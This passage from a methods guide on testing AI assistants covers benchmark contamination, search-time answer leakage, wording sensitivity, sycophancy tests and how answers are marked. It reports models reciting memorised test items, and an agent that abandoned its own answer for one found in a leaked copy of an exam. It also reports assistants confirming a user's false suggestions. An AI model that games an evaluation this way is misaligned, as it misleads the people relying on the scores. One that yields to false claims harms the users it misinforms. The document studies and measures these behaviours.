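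This method needs a lot of questions. With 100 old and 100 new questions and scores around 80%, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of nearly 6 points, so a drop of 8 points could easily be due to chance. The method also doesn't detect training on near copies of the questions, which can raise scores on both sets.

Rewording the old questions takes less work than writing new ones, but Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, found that it can make clean models look contaminated. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, rewording lowered even uncontaminated models' scores by about 21 points because it made the questions harder. Xiao and Cheng therefore compared each model's drop with that of a clean model. Rewording also failed to detect models that other researchers had deliberately trained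 on the reworded questions, and detecting those models required newly written questions.

### Getting a model to recite the test

To check whether a test question was in a model's training data, a tester can give the model the question's first words and see whether it supplies the rest. A correct completion proves little if the rest is easy to guess, but a long, exact match that includes details nobody would guess is much stronger evidence.

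OpenAI used a version of this method on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks taken from public software projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how GPT-5 questioned three other models for up to 15 turns per task to find out what they had memorized. For some tasks, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the original bug fix or exact details of the task description. Gemini needed only a task's ID number. These examples don't show how often this happens or how many points memorization added to any score.

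OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 and asked other developers to do the same. Its other reason was faulty marking. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier model had often failed and found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%). Some of the automatic tests required a function name that the instructions didn't mention. A model that has memorized the original fix can supply the name and pass, while a better programmer may fail. If those 82 tasks were impossible without inside knowledge, the highest score possible without it would be about 84%, and the best reported score was already 80.9%.

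*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a more systematic search in November 2026. The researchers tested four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. They gave each one some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next questions from the test in order, with their correct answers, and in one case copied a spelling mistake. Over the full experiment, it reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a programming test, and 80% of GSM8k, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% and 0.8%.

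The researchers counted only complete, exact copies, so they missed reworded items and anything a model had learned but didn't reproduce. A model can also produce an exact copy of a question it never saw in training. WinoGrande's questions come in nearly identical pairs, so a model can produce one by changing a word or two in the other. All four models produced exact copies of 13% to 14% of that test.

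A finished assistant normally stops after answering, so recitation is harder to provoke, but its reasoning may still reveal that it has seen the test. One task in the same study asked for four-part harmony in the style of Bach and set no limits on the voices. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave the exact range that the hidden marking program checked for each of the four voices. A model trained on music books might guess standard vocal ranges, so this is weaker evidence than a copied spelling mistake. But K3.1 Pro mentioned apparent hidden rules while solving 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3.

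### Searching the training text

The most direct check is to look for the test in the training data, but most leading developers don't publish theirs, so some researchers search the web instead. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) looked up 513 questions from the MMLU exam and flagged the 13.8% for which the search results contained both a good part of the question's wording and the correct answer. The correct answer alone appeared for 25.3%, though some of those answers may be common words or phrases.

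A model may never have been trained on a question that appears on the web. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) points out that a web search can also miss material that a developer bought or commissioned. The study found contamination of 1% to 47%, depending on the benchmark. The leaked questions clearly raised scores on ARC and HellaSwag but made little difference on MMLU, so the share of leaked questions is a poor guide to how much a score has risen.

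Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the published training data of the AI model Olmo 3 for near copies of test questions. They used one AI model to find passages with similar meaning and another to judge them. A typical near copy set the same programming exercise in different words. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a harder programming test. Developers usually filter out test questions by looking for long runs of identical text, but no single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these near copies.

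The researchers then trained models on near copies of half the questions in MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles. The near copies made up 4 in every 10,000 training items, about the rate they had estimated for real training data. Scores on the other half of MuSR rose by 10 to 11 points. Gains mostly didn't carry over to related tests, but the test related to MuSR was so hard that Olmo scored close to chance on it, so a gain may not have shown up there.

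Filtering can also miss exact copies. Olmo's developers filter their training data, but one of the training sets still contained nearly half of the ZebraLogic test, or possibly more, word for word. They have since fixed the error, which nobody outside the project could have found if the data had been private.

### Comparing scores before and after a cutoff

A model can't have trained on a question that appeared after its training ended. If it does much better on older questions than on newer ones, the older ones may have been in its training data. The gap could also arise because the newer questions are harder or concern facts the model never had a chance to learn.

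A model's scores can also hold steady after its training cutoff even though it trained on the source material. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had an AI model write 1,643 multi-step questions from maths and physics papers published over 26 months. Eight models scored about 2 points higher, on average, on questions from papers published after their training cutoffs. But when they removed words from the papers' summaries and asked models to fill the gaps, scores usually fell after the cutoff. In one set of papers, three models lost between 3.5 and 5.3 points.

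So scores on the same kind of source can drop or hold steady, depending on how the tester writes the questions. Rewriting probably makes it harder for a model to recognise a text from its training data. That is a reason to rewrite questions, but it also means that a steady score doesn't prove a benchmark is free of material the model was trained on.

### Answers found during the test

An assistant with web search can find a test's answers even if they were not in its model's training data. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) gave three Perplexity agents the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam. For about 3.4% of the questions, the agents found copies of the exam with its answers on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data. In one case, an agent worked out an answer, then found the published one and switched to it. Across the tests in the study,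 accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15% when the researchers blocked Hugging Face.

The effect on the whole score is

inflation = share of questions with a leaked answer × rise in accuracy on those questions

For Humanity's Last Exam, that is about 0.034 × 15, or half a percentage point. A difference that small could still affect a close ranking because it didn't help all agents equally. Agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic almost never opened a Hugging Face page.

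Blocking one site isn't enough when many others carry the same questions. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied medical exams, which students copy onto forums and revision sites. On one exam, MedQA, Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 sampled questions. On another, MedMCQA, Alibaba's Tongyi agent found the answer to about 24% of the questions. It got about 95% of those right, compared with 84% when its searches led to similar sites but didn't reveal the question or answer. If the two groups were equally hard, the leaks added about 2.5 points to its score.

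Restricting search to pages from before a certain date doesn't work well either. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested this with questions about events that had since happened. With Google's date filter on, 71% of the questions turned up at least one page with major information from after the cutoff date, and 41% turned up at least one page with the answer. Some sites update old articles without changing the date, or show newer headlines beside them.

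A tester can turn search off, but then the test no longer covers the product most people use. It is better to keep search on, publish nothing about the questions beforehand and save the links each assistant cites. If an assistant finds a page that contains the tester's question and answer, the tester should drop that question for every assistant. Angulo and colleagues point out that testers should repeat this check in each test run, because a benchmark that was clean last month may be online today. This can happen quickly, as Full Fact saw when models corrected their answers after it published its fact checks.

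### Whether contamination changes the order

If leaks add five points to every score, the ranking stays the same. The order of two assistants changes only if the worse one's gain from leaks exceeds the better one's by more than the true gap between them. For example, if A's true score is 86% and B's is 84%, and leaks add one point to A and five to B, B will come first with 89% to A's 87%.

The best evidence that this is rare comes from Xiao and Cheng, who ranked 47 public models on 3,691 questions from four benchmarks, first as originally worded and then reworded. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The method could detect cheating, since a model deliberately trained on GSM8k's test questions fell 17 places on that benchmark after rewording. Of the 188 combinations of model and benchmark, only three showed clear signs that a model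 had gained more than its peers.

Most of these models, including Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, are now two or three generations old. They also range from weak to strong, so the correlation would stay close to 1 even if the top two swapped places. The study is good evidence that leaks don't turn a poor model into a leading one, but weaker evidence about how leaks affect the order of closely matched top models.

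*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* seems to show the opposite. ERNIE had the highest average of the four base models, at 85.2%. When the researchers counted every question a model could recite as wrong, ERNIE dropped to 68.6% and last place. This penalty is too harsh to give a fair order, because it also removes credit for questions the model could have solved anyway. On GSM8k, ERNIE's score fell from 91.2% to 17.2%, but the published figures also allow a different calculation:

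accuracy on questions it recited = (91.2 − 17.2) ÷ 80.1 ≈ 92%

accuracy on questions it didn't recite = 17.2 ÷ 19.9 ≈ 86%

By this estimate, leaks added about 5 points to ERNIE's GSM8k score, not 74. The true figure could be higher, since ERNIE may have been trained on questions that it didn't reproduce. ERNIE's lead over the second-placed model was also about 5 points, so its first place is in doubt, but the study doesn't show that it belongs last.

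Fresh questions can also change rankings for reasons other than leaked questions. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tests search agents on 335 questions that depend on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. Agents scored 25 to 40 points lower than on the older BrowseComp test, and their ranking on older tests did not reliably predict how they would do on this one. Many agents had been guessing answers from general knowledge, then searching to confirm them. Without searching, one model, MiniMax M2.5, could answer 44.5% of the BrowseComp questions within four tries, while no model reached 2% on the new set. The researchers don't attribute the difference to leaked questions alone, because a model can know a fact without having seen the test.

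When models differ widely in ability, contamination usually changes their scores more than their ranking. But leading assistants often score within a few points of one another, so a leak that helps one of them could easily decide which ranks first.

### Secret questions and outside checks

Keeping questions secret is the simplest defence, but it also hides mistakes in them. When OpenAI dropped the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken. OpenAI could find the faults because it had the tasks. A secret test might contain just as many faults, and outsiders would have to trust the tester.

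Writing fresh questions for each round keeps earlier leaks from affecting the results, but good questions take a lot of work. The GSM1k team started with 2,108 problems and kept 1,205. For *LiveBrowseComp*, three people checked each question independently, and a fourth cross-checked their work. Fresh sets also vary in difficulty, as NewsGuard's false claims did, so the tester should compare assistants only within a round.

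A small public sample lets readers see what the questions are like. The GSM1k paper includes 50 examples, and Google published about a fifth of Humanity's First Exam. But developers can also copy the sample, and the MuSR experiment shows that practice on some questions can raise scores on the rest. It is safer to write the sample separately and leave it out of the score.

Sealing the questions and publishing them later lets outsiders check the test. Before the test, the tester can publish a digital fingerprint of the file containing the questions and answers. This short code doesn't reveal the contents, but it would change if anyone altered even one character. When the tester releases the file, anyone can confirm that it is the original and look for bad questions or wrong marks. Zhang and colleagues promised to release GSM1k by June 2025, or earlier if three independently developed open models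 reached 95%.

Once a tester releases a set of questions, it can't be used in future tests, but this matters little for a ranking of assistants that expires after two months. The tester can publish each round's questions, answers and marks as soon as the next round replaces it. Until then, an outside expert can review the whole set in confidence.

#### Asking a question reveals it

No question stays completely secret, because the tester has to send it to the company whose assistant is being tested. The company receives the question but not the official answer, though its own experts could write one. The GSM1k team had to send every problem it used to commercial models through their APIs. The researchers believed that companies don't usually train on such data, but held back a small number of finished problems as a precaution.

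A question is fairly safe the first time a tester asks it, since a company can't train on a question it hasn't received. The risk comes when the tester asks it again months later. Testers should turn off any setting that allows training on their conversations, use accounts that don't identify them, and normally retire each question after one round.

A tester who reuses questions can check for leaks. Suppose an assistant gets 88% of 300 old questions right, but 82% of 300 new ones. The 6-point gap has a standard error of about 3 points, so it is probably real, but the new questions may just be harder. If the other assistants also drop about 6 points, difficulty is the likelier explanation. If they don't drop at all, the first assistant has probably benefited from seeing the old questions, and the tester should rank all the assistants on the new ones alone.

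## Asking each question in several wordings and several times

Even a fresh question has to be put in particular words, and other words might get a different answer. Here are three versions of the deposit question:

- How many days does a landlord in England have to protect a tenant's deposit?
- my landlord in england took my deposit, whats the deadline for him to put it in a scheme
- QUESTION: Time allowed for a landlord in England to protect a tenant's deposit. ANSWER:

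The answer to all three is 30 days. If an assistant gets the first right and the second wrong, the cause may be prompt sensitivity, which is a change in score caused by wording or format when the question stays the same. Leaving out "England" would change the question, because other parts of the UK have their own rules. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) uses a stricter definition of a variant, which also requires the form of the answer, the level of reasoning and the scoring method to stay the same.

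### Early findings

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues changed only the layout of prompts, such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation after a label like "Passage". They compared each model's best and worst scores across ten layouts on 53 tasks. The largest gap was 76 percentage points, for Llama 2 13B, but the median gap was 7.5. GPT-3.5, tested with more layouts, had a largest gap of 56 points and a median of 6.4.

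No layout was best for every model, so using the same layout for all of them doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. In a comparison of two Llama 2 models, when one won by at least two points in one layout, the other won by at least two points in another layout about 14% of the time.

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, reworded the instructions for 39 tasks and tested 20 models, collecting about 6.5 million answers. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered one model's performance by 28% on average and raised that of a larger model from the same family by 46%. On one task, a model came first with one wording and ninth with another. That was the most extreme pair the researchers found for the task, and they used only 100 examples per wording, so some of the change may be due to chance.

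The order of multiple-choice options matters too. In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) found that small changes to the format or scoring of the MMLU exam moved some of eleven models by up to eight places in the ranking. When they shuffled the options in three subjects, one model fell from third place to ninth, though the top two kept their places. All eleven scored between 24% and 45% on the shuffled questions, where guessing would get about 25%, so several were close together and a few were hardly better than guessing.

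### How much came from crude marking

Many of these early tests did not assess the meaning of a written answer. For multiple-choice questions, the software often chose the option to which the model gave the highest probability. In other tests, it searched the answer for an exact phrase, so "thirty days" could be marked wrong if the answer key had "30 days". Rewording a question might change how a model phrased its answer without changing the answer's meaning.

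*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with twelve prompt templates on six benchmarks, and marked the answers both with crude rules and with an AI marker that judged their meaning. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2 scored from 25% to 90% under the crude rules, depending on the template. The standard deviation across templates was 28 points under the crude rules and half a point with the AI marker. For four open models, the average correlation between the rankings from different templates rose from 0.30 with the crude rules to 0.92 with the AI marker. On a maths test, careful rules that recognised equivalent expressions did about as well as the AI marker, so the problem was crude rules rather than automatic marking in general.

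Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of how answers are marked. That is convincing for total scores, but less so for single answers. For each benchmark, they also had people mark one model's answers to 50 questions. The verdict changed at least once across the twelve templates on 27% of the questions. The share was 12% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and 48% on GPQA, which has very hard science questions.

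As with repeated runs, these changes largely cancel out in the total score. Gemma 2's verdicts changed on 14% of the ARC-Challenge questions. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and the model has an even chance of getting each of 140 right in any given wording, while the other 860 never change. From one wording to the next, the score would have a standard deviation of

√(140 × 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.6 percentage points

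That is close to the half point Hua and colleagues measured. The wording would barely affect the ranking, but a user who asked one of those 140 questions would notice the difference.

### Measurements on newer models

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested two commercial models from 2025 on six multiple-choice tests. The table shows the average number of percentage points each model lost with the most damaging change of each kind.

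| Change to the question | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors, split words, extra spaces and the like | 6.5 | 9.3 |
| Added material, such as a persona or an emotional phrase | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Quotation marks, spaces or blank lines around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Rewording by an AI model | 0.4 | 5.7 |

These are worst cases, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which probably made it look more fragile than it is in ordinary use. But step-by-step reasoning reduced Claude's average loss on three kinds of damaged text only from 2.8 points to 2.4. The researchers also ran each version only once, so they couldn't separate the effect of wording from ordinary variation between runs.

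In the paper, a single change altered the ranking in 63% of cases. This result applies only to six open-weight Llama and Qwen models, not to Claude or GPT-5.

Two models can score the same on the original questions and still differ greatly in robustness. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) tested how well models understand what computer code does. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 99.1% on the original questions, but on altered versions GPT-5.2 dropped to about 80% while Gemini stayed at 99%. The much smaller GPT-5 Nano also lost almost nothing. The result is a reason not to assume that strong models are robust, though working through code is very different from answering a question about deposits.

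Humanity's First Exam tests models released in 2026, but its variants change objects and layouts as well as words, so its scores can't show the effect of wording alone.

With competent marking, a sensible rewording of a clear question seems likely to change a current assistant's total score by between almost nothing and about six points. Typing errors may lower it by more. A six-point change is enough to swap two neighbours in a ranking, but it is far smaller than the 76 points that *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) still cites in its review of the problem. That figure was the most extreme result for a model from 2023.

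### When the user suggests a wrong answer

"My landlord has 60 days to protect my deposit, doesn't he?" adds a false suggestion to the deposit question, so it is more than a rewording. It tests whether an assistant corrects the user, as do the false details added to the questions about BBC News stories.

Researchers at the Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT) and Georgia Tech built a test of this called HAUNT, described in *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?* (Dutta, Datta and colleagues, 2025). It used 1,000 popular films and 1,000 novels. Each of five models wrote two true and two false statements about every film and book, and later judged the statements without seeing its own labels. The researchers then brought up the false statements in conversation, as a mistaken user might. Claude resisted the false statements best, GPT and Grok did moderately well, and Gemini and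 DeepSeek did worst, accepting them nearly half the time, according to RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie*.

The five models didn't take the same test, because each was tested on false statements it had written itself. A model that wrote obvious falsehoods would have had an easier test, but Claude doesn't seem to have done that. When the other four models judged the film statements, they agreed with Claude's labels about 86% of the time and with GPT-5's about 95%, so Claude's statements were either subtler or more often mislabelled.

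In a simpler experiment, the researchers made the same suggestion to every model. After some small talk about a film, they asked, "what about the scene with the Hitler reference?" If necessary, they pressed the point once more. The table shows the share of films for which each model confirmed such a scene.

| Model | After the first suggestion | After the second |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 7.8% | 9.2% |
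| Grok 4 | 34.1% | 39.3% |
| GPT-5 | 46.1% | 67.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.0% | 55.7% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 58.5% | 77.3% |

These aren't error rates, because about 12% of the films really do mention Hitler. A perfect model would have confirmed about 12%, and one that denied everything would have been right about 88% of the time. The ranking also depends on how hard the user pushes. GPT-5 gave in slightly less often than Gemini at first, but more often by the end. RIT adds that the apps may behave differently from the API versions, and all five models are now old.

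To test a current assistant, a tester could ask each question neutrally, then ask it again in a new chat while suggesting a wrong answer. The tester should publish the share of right answers that the assistant abandons. The tester should also suggest the right answer to some questions that the assistant got wrong, because an assistant that never changes its answer would score perfectly on the first measure but frustrate users who are right. Neither result belongs in the ordinary error rate, for the same reason that results from NewsGuard's leading prompts don't.

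### Product.ai's shopping test

Product.ai's test of September 2026 is a rare example of putting the same questions to named assistants repeatedly. Product.ai asked the free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity each of 220 questions five times. The News International reports 8,794 answers, six fewer than the 8,800 expected from these eight services.

The share of questions with a repeatable factual conflict, 86%, is high partly because so many services were tested. Suppose each service independently has a 20% chance of consistently giving some detail that contradicts the rest. With four services, at least one would do so on 59% of the questions (1 − 0.8⁴). With eight equally reliable services, the figure would be 83%. Questions that compared two products produced a conflict 97% of the time, compared with 75% for plain factual questions, presumably because comparisons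 get longer answers with more details that can conflict.

The figures for individual services are more useful to a buyer. Gemini's free version contradicted itself most often, on 29% of questions. Costly errors were least common with paid Perplexity (14%) and paid ChatGPT (17%) and most common with free Gemini (56%). Paying made a large difference with Claude (44% free, 21% paid) but hardly any with Gemini (56% free, 54% paid). The coverage doesn't explain what made an error costly. Where the testers could check a price, 85% of the answers gave the current one, and the rest were off by a median of $300.

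Product.ai is a company that checks product claims, so it gains if shoppers distrust the alternatives. That incentive might affect the choice of questions or what counts as a conflict, but it doesn't explain why some services did so much better than others.

Perplexity's 3-point lead over ChatGPT is also less certain than 1,100 answers each might suggest, because a tester learns much less from five answers to one question about a mattress than from answers to five different questions. If the assistants were perfectly consistent, the repeats would add no information, and the lead would have a standard error of about 3.4 points.

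### Dividing the effort

A tester who can afford a few hundred marked answers per assistant has to divide them between questions, wordings and runs. Suppose there are Q questions, each in W wordings, and the tester asks every wording R times. Then

squared standard error = a/Q + b/(QW) + c/(QWR)

Here a is the variance (squared standard deviation) in the chance of a right answer between questions, b is the variance in that chance between wordings of one question, and c is the variance in the result from run to run. More questions reduce all three terms, more wordings reduce the last two, and more runs reduce only the last.

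For example, if the standard deviations are 0.30 for questions, 0.15 for wordings and 0.20 for runs, the variances are a = 0.09, b = 0.0225 and c = 0.04. Their sum, 0.1525, is about the variance of right-or-wrong scores for an assistant that is right 81% of the time.

| Questions | Wordings | Runs | Answers to mark | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 1 | 40 | 6.2 points |
| 40 | 1 | 5 | 200 | 5.5 points |
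| 40 | 5 | 1 | 200 | 5.1 points |
| 40 | 5 | 4 | 800 | 4.9 points |
| 100 | 2 | 1 | 200 | 3.5 points |
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 200 | 2.8 points |

Asking 200 different questions once each gives a much more precise score than asking 40 questions twenty times each, and takes a quarter of the marking. Repetition cannot reduce the uncertainty in the 40-question score below 4.7 points, because those questions may be unusually easy or hard for the assistant being tested.

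The three standard deviations are assumed, but real measurements suggest they are reasonable. In the example, the correlation between two runs of the same question in the same wording is 0.74. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found correlations between 0.59 and 0.95 for different models on a programming benchmark. At 0.95, even unlimited runs would reduce the standard error by only 2.5%. At 0.59, they would reduce it by 23%, which a tester could also achieve with 70% more questions.

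Repeats are somewhat more useful for comparing assistants than the table suggests. Asking every assistant the same questions reduces the effect of a hard or easy set on the gaps between their scores, but not the effect of variation between runs. New questions still reduce every term, so they remain the better choice when they are easy to produce.

They may not be cheap, since someone has to write each one and establish the right answer. If every repeat uses a new wording, the best number of answers per question is roughly

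√((b + c) ÷ a × cost of a new question ÷ cost of marking an answer)

With the same variances, if a new question costs ten times as much as marking an answer, the best number of wordings is √(0.69 × 10), or 2.6. So a tester of one assistant should ask each question in two or three wordings. But if the tester ranks five assistants, the cost of each question is spread over all five, while each assistant's answers still have to be marked. The cost ratio then falls from ten to two and the best number of wordings to 1.2, so asking once is best again.

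#### When more questions don't help

The formula assumes that each question has its own wording. If the tester adds the same instruction to every question, such as "answer in one sentence", and it happens to suit one assistant, the advantage runs through the whole test. Suppose the effect of such an instruction on a score has a standard deviation of 2 points. The standard error with 200 questions is then 3.4 points instead of 2.8, and with a million questions it would still be about 2. The remedy is to use several instructions, or better, none. (An AI marker with a soft spot for one assistant creates the same kind of floor, as *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out.)

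It also helps to have several people write the questions in their own style, some with typing errors, and to send every assistant the same text. AI models can write alternative wordings quickly, but someone has to check them. Mizrahi and colleagues rejected about 10% of the automatic rewordings for one benchmark and 16% for another. AI rewordings may also be too easy, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that this is because they tidy up the language or because models do better on text written by a model.

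### Measuring consistency

Measuring consistency requires repeating some questions, but not all of them. In a test of 200 questions, the tester can pick 40 at random and ask each in three wordings, three times per wording, always in a new chat. This adds 320 answers per assistant to the original 200. The ranking can still use only the first answer to each question, so that all 200 questions count equally.

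The pattern of the nine answers can suggest why an assistant is inconsistent. If it is right three times out of three with two of the wordings and never with the third, the wording is probably to blame. If it is right once or twice out of three with every wording, its answers probably vary at random. Nine answers are too few to settle every case, and certainly too few to show which of three similar wordings is best. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a study of brand recommendations, measured how dependably one or more runs pick up stable differences, on a scale from 0 to 1. A single run scored 0.84 for 250 different questions put to three models, but even five runs scored only 0.27 for five versions of one question put to Gemini.

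The published figure could be the share of the 40 questions on which the verdict changed at least once. The number of answers per question must be published with it, because more attempts reveal more changes. If an assistant has a 90% chance of answering a question correctly each time, it will give at least one right and one wrong answer 27% of the time when asked three times, and 61% of the time when asked nine times. Product.ai's 29% for Gemini, from five runs, therefore isn't comparable with a figure from three or nine.

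If the verdict changes on 10 of the 40 repeated questions, the share is 25%, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Forty questions are enough to distinguish an assistant whose verdict changes on 10% of questions from one whose verdict changes on nearly half, but not to rank two assistants at 20% and 25%. To rank assistants by consistency, the tester would have to repeat many more of the 200 questions.

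## Marking the answers

Someone has to decide which of the assistants' answers are wrong. If three assistants are asked how long a landlord in England has to protect a deposit, one might say "30 days", another "about a month", and the third "30 days" followed by a made-up exception. A strict marker would pass only the first answer, while a lenient one might pass all three.

A fixed procedure reduces such differences:

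1. Write the rubric (the rules by which a marker grades an answer) before seeing any answers. For each question it should give the right answer, the source, the errors that fail an answer and the omissions that don't matter.
2. Remove the assistants' names and any formatting that gives them away.
3. Have two markers grade the same sample without consulting each other, then compare their marks.
4. Settle disagreements by a rule chosen in advance, such as letting a third marker decide.
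5. Keep every answer with its date, links, marks and the reasons for them.

Even a careful rubric will fail to cover some kinds of answer. The tester can find many of these gaps by trying the rubric on practice questions. If an answer the rubric doesn't cover turns up later, the tester should decide how to mark it without knowing which assistant wrote it, record the new rule, and re-mark every answer the rule affects.

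Removing the assistants' names does little to hide who wrote each answer if one assistant always ends with an offer of more help. The tester can cut such phrases, convert everything to plain text and put all links in one style. To check whether this worked, the tester can ask the markers to guess which assistant wrote each answer. With four assistants, random guesses would be right about 25% of the time, so a marker who is right 60% of the time isn't marking blind.

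### The broadcasters' study of 2025

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest marking exercises. In May and June 2025, 22 organisations in 18 countries put news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. All of them asked the same 30 questions, based on what audiences had searched for, and some added local ones. 271 journalists marked 3,062 answers, 2,709 of them to the shared questions.

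The EBU used five criteria:

- accuracy, including the accuracy of quotations
- sourcing: whether the cited sources support the claims
- opinion and fact: whether the answer keeps them apart
- editorialising: whether the answer adds a judgment that seems to come from the broadcaster
- context: whether a non-expert gets enough information to understand the answer

For each criterion, a journalist could record no issues, some issues, significant issues or "don't know". An accuracy issue was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. That isn't always easy to judge. For example, Gemini said that a new British law would make it illegal to buy disposable vapes, when the law banned only their sale and supply. One journalist might call that error significant because a reader could fear prosecution, and another might not.

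Overall, 45% of the answers to the common questions had at least one significant issue. The table gives the share for each assistant. The last three columns are calculated from the EBU's published counts. The accuracy column leaves out quotations, which the journalists marked separately.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Accuracy | Sourcing | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 16.3% | 14.8% | 9.7% |
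| ChatGPT | 36% | 19.9% | 23.6% | 10.0% |
| Copilot | 37% | 18.4% | 15.4% | 23.3% |
| Gemini | 76% | 13.9% | 71.6% | 12.6% |

Gemini had the fewest significant accuracy issues and by far the most sourcing issues. Without Gemini, the overall figure would be about 34%. Many of Gemini's sourcing issues arose because 42% of its answers had no link to a specific page, which the EBU counted as a significant issue.

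DW's *AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study reveals* (2025) reports that 20% of the assistants' answers had significant accuracy issues, including misquotations. This is the better figure for how often the assistants got the news badly wrong. The article opens by saying that they misrepresent news content 45% of the time, but that figure includes answers without links, which can still be accurate.

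#### Training and checking the journalists

Coordinators at each organisation briefed the journalists, using written and video material from the central team. The material defined each criterion and gave examples of "some" and "significant" issues. Every answer was dated, and the journalists judged it by the facts on that day, so assistants didn't lose marks if a story changed later. Copilot was still wrong by this standard when, in late May, it named Francis as the current pope and gave the date of his death in the same answer.

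After the marking, each organisation's project team reviewed every significant issue, and the central team made another check. Reviewing the reported issues catches marking that was too harsh, but it is a poor way to find errors the journalists missed. The EBU's account of its method doesn't mention having two journalists mark the same answers, and gives no figure for agreement between markers.

This matters because the share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% to 67% between organisations. Each organisation marked about 120 answers to the common questions, so the standard error was about 4.5 percentage points, too small for chance to explain that range. The assistants may be worse in some languages, or some journalists may have been stricter. Language can't be the whole explanation, since DW and the BBC both tested in English, and DW found significant issues in 53% of answers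 while the BBC found them in 37% (though the BBC's figure includes its local questions). If every organisation had also marked the same 50 English answers, the EBU could have measured the difference in strictness.

The comparison between assistants is safer, because every organisation marked all four. A strict newsroom would raise all their problem rates.

According to DW, the journalists didn't know which assistant had written each answer, but some may have guessed. Gemini made sourcing claims that were wrong or impossible to check in 54% of its answers, often with phrases such as "according to RTVE and other sources". No other assistant did so in more than 4%. A journalist who recognised this habit could still mark a missing link fairly, since the link is either there or not, but might have judged a vaguer criterion such as context more harshly.

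#### Broadcasters judging the use of their own work

One objection is that news organisations were judging products that use their work and compete for their audience. EBU (2025) announced the results while urging regulators to enforce laws on media pluralism and information integrity. The study's foreword also includes a call for more control over how assistants use publishers' content.

The test's design also reflects this interest. Each question began with an instruction such as "Use BBC News sources where possible", which few ordinary users would type. The EBU acknowledges that this instruction may have led Gemini to name broadcasters whose articles it hadn't linked to, so Gemini's 72% may overstate its sourcing problems in everyday use. But broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the blocks for the test, which may have helped the assistants.

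The EBU can reasonably reply that the journalists didn't take marks off an assistant for using other publishers, and that the organisers didn't consider difficulty when choosing the questions. Journalists also know their own articles well, so they can spot an altered quotation quickly. When the BBC published its first round in February 2025, OpenAI responded that ChatGPT helps people discover quality content, but didn't dispute the marks.

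The objection is strongest for editorialising and sourcing, where the broadcasters' reputations were at stake. It is weak for accuracy, because an answer that named Francis as the current pope was wrong whoever marked it. A general dislike of AI assistants also doesn't explain why Gemini did so much worse than Perplexity. If outside experts re-marked a random sample, that would largely settle the matter.

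#### The BBC's two rounds

The BBC is the only participant with results from two rounds. The share of its answers with a significant issue fell from 51% (of 362 answers in December 2024) to 37% (of 237 in mid-2025). The 14-point fall is more than three times its standard error (about 4 points, assuming the answers are independent), so chance is unlikely to explain it.

The assistants' true improvement may still be larger or smaller than 14 points. The first round used business or paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, and the second used free ones, which would tend to hide an improvement. But the organisers had to choose the second round's common questions further ahead, so it probably included fewer fast-moving stories, which are difficult for assistants. Accuracy issues fell by less, from 31% to 25%, and only Gemini and Copilot improved on accuracy.

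The EBU said in 2025 that it wanted to repeat the research regularly. It was still quoting the October 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), and a search in early December 2026 found no later round.

### How well two markers agree

Suppose two markers grade the same 100 answers. Both pass 70 and both fail 10. They disagree on the other 20, with each marker failing ten that the other passes. Their 80% agreement sounds respectable.

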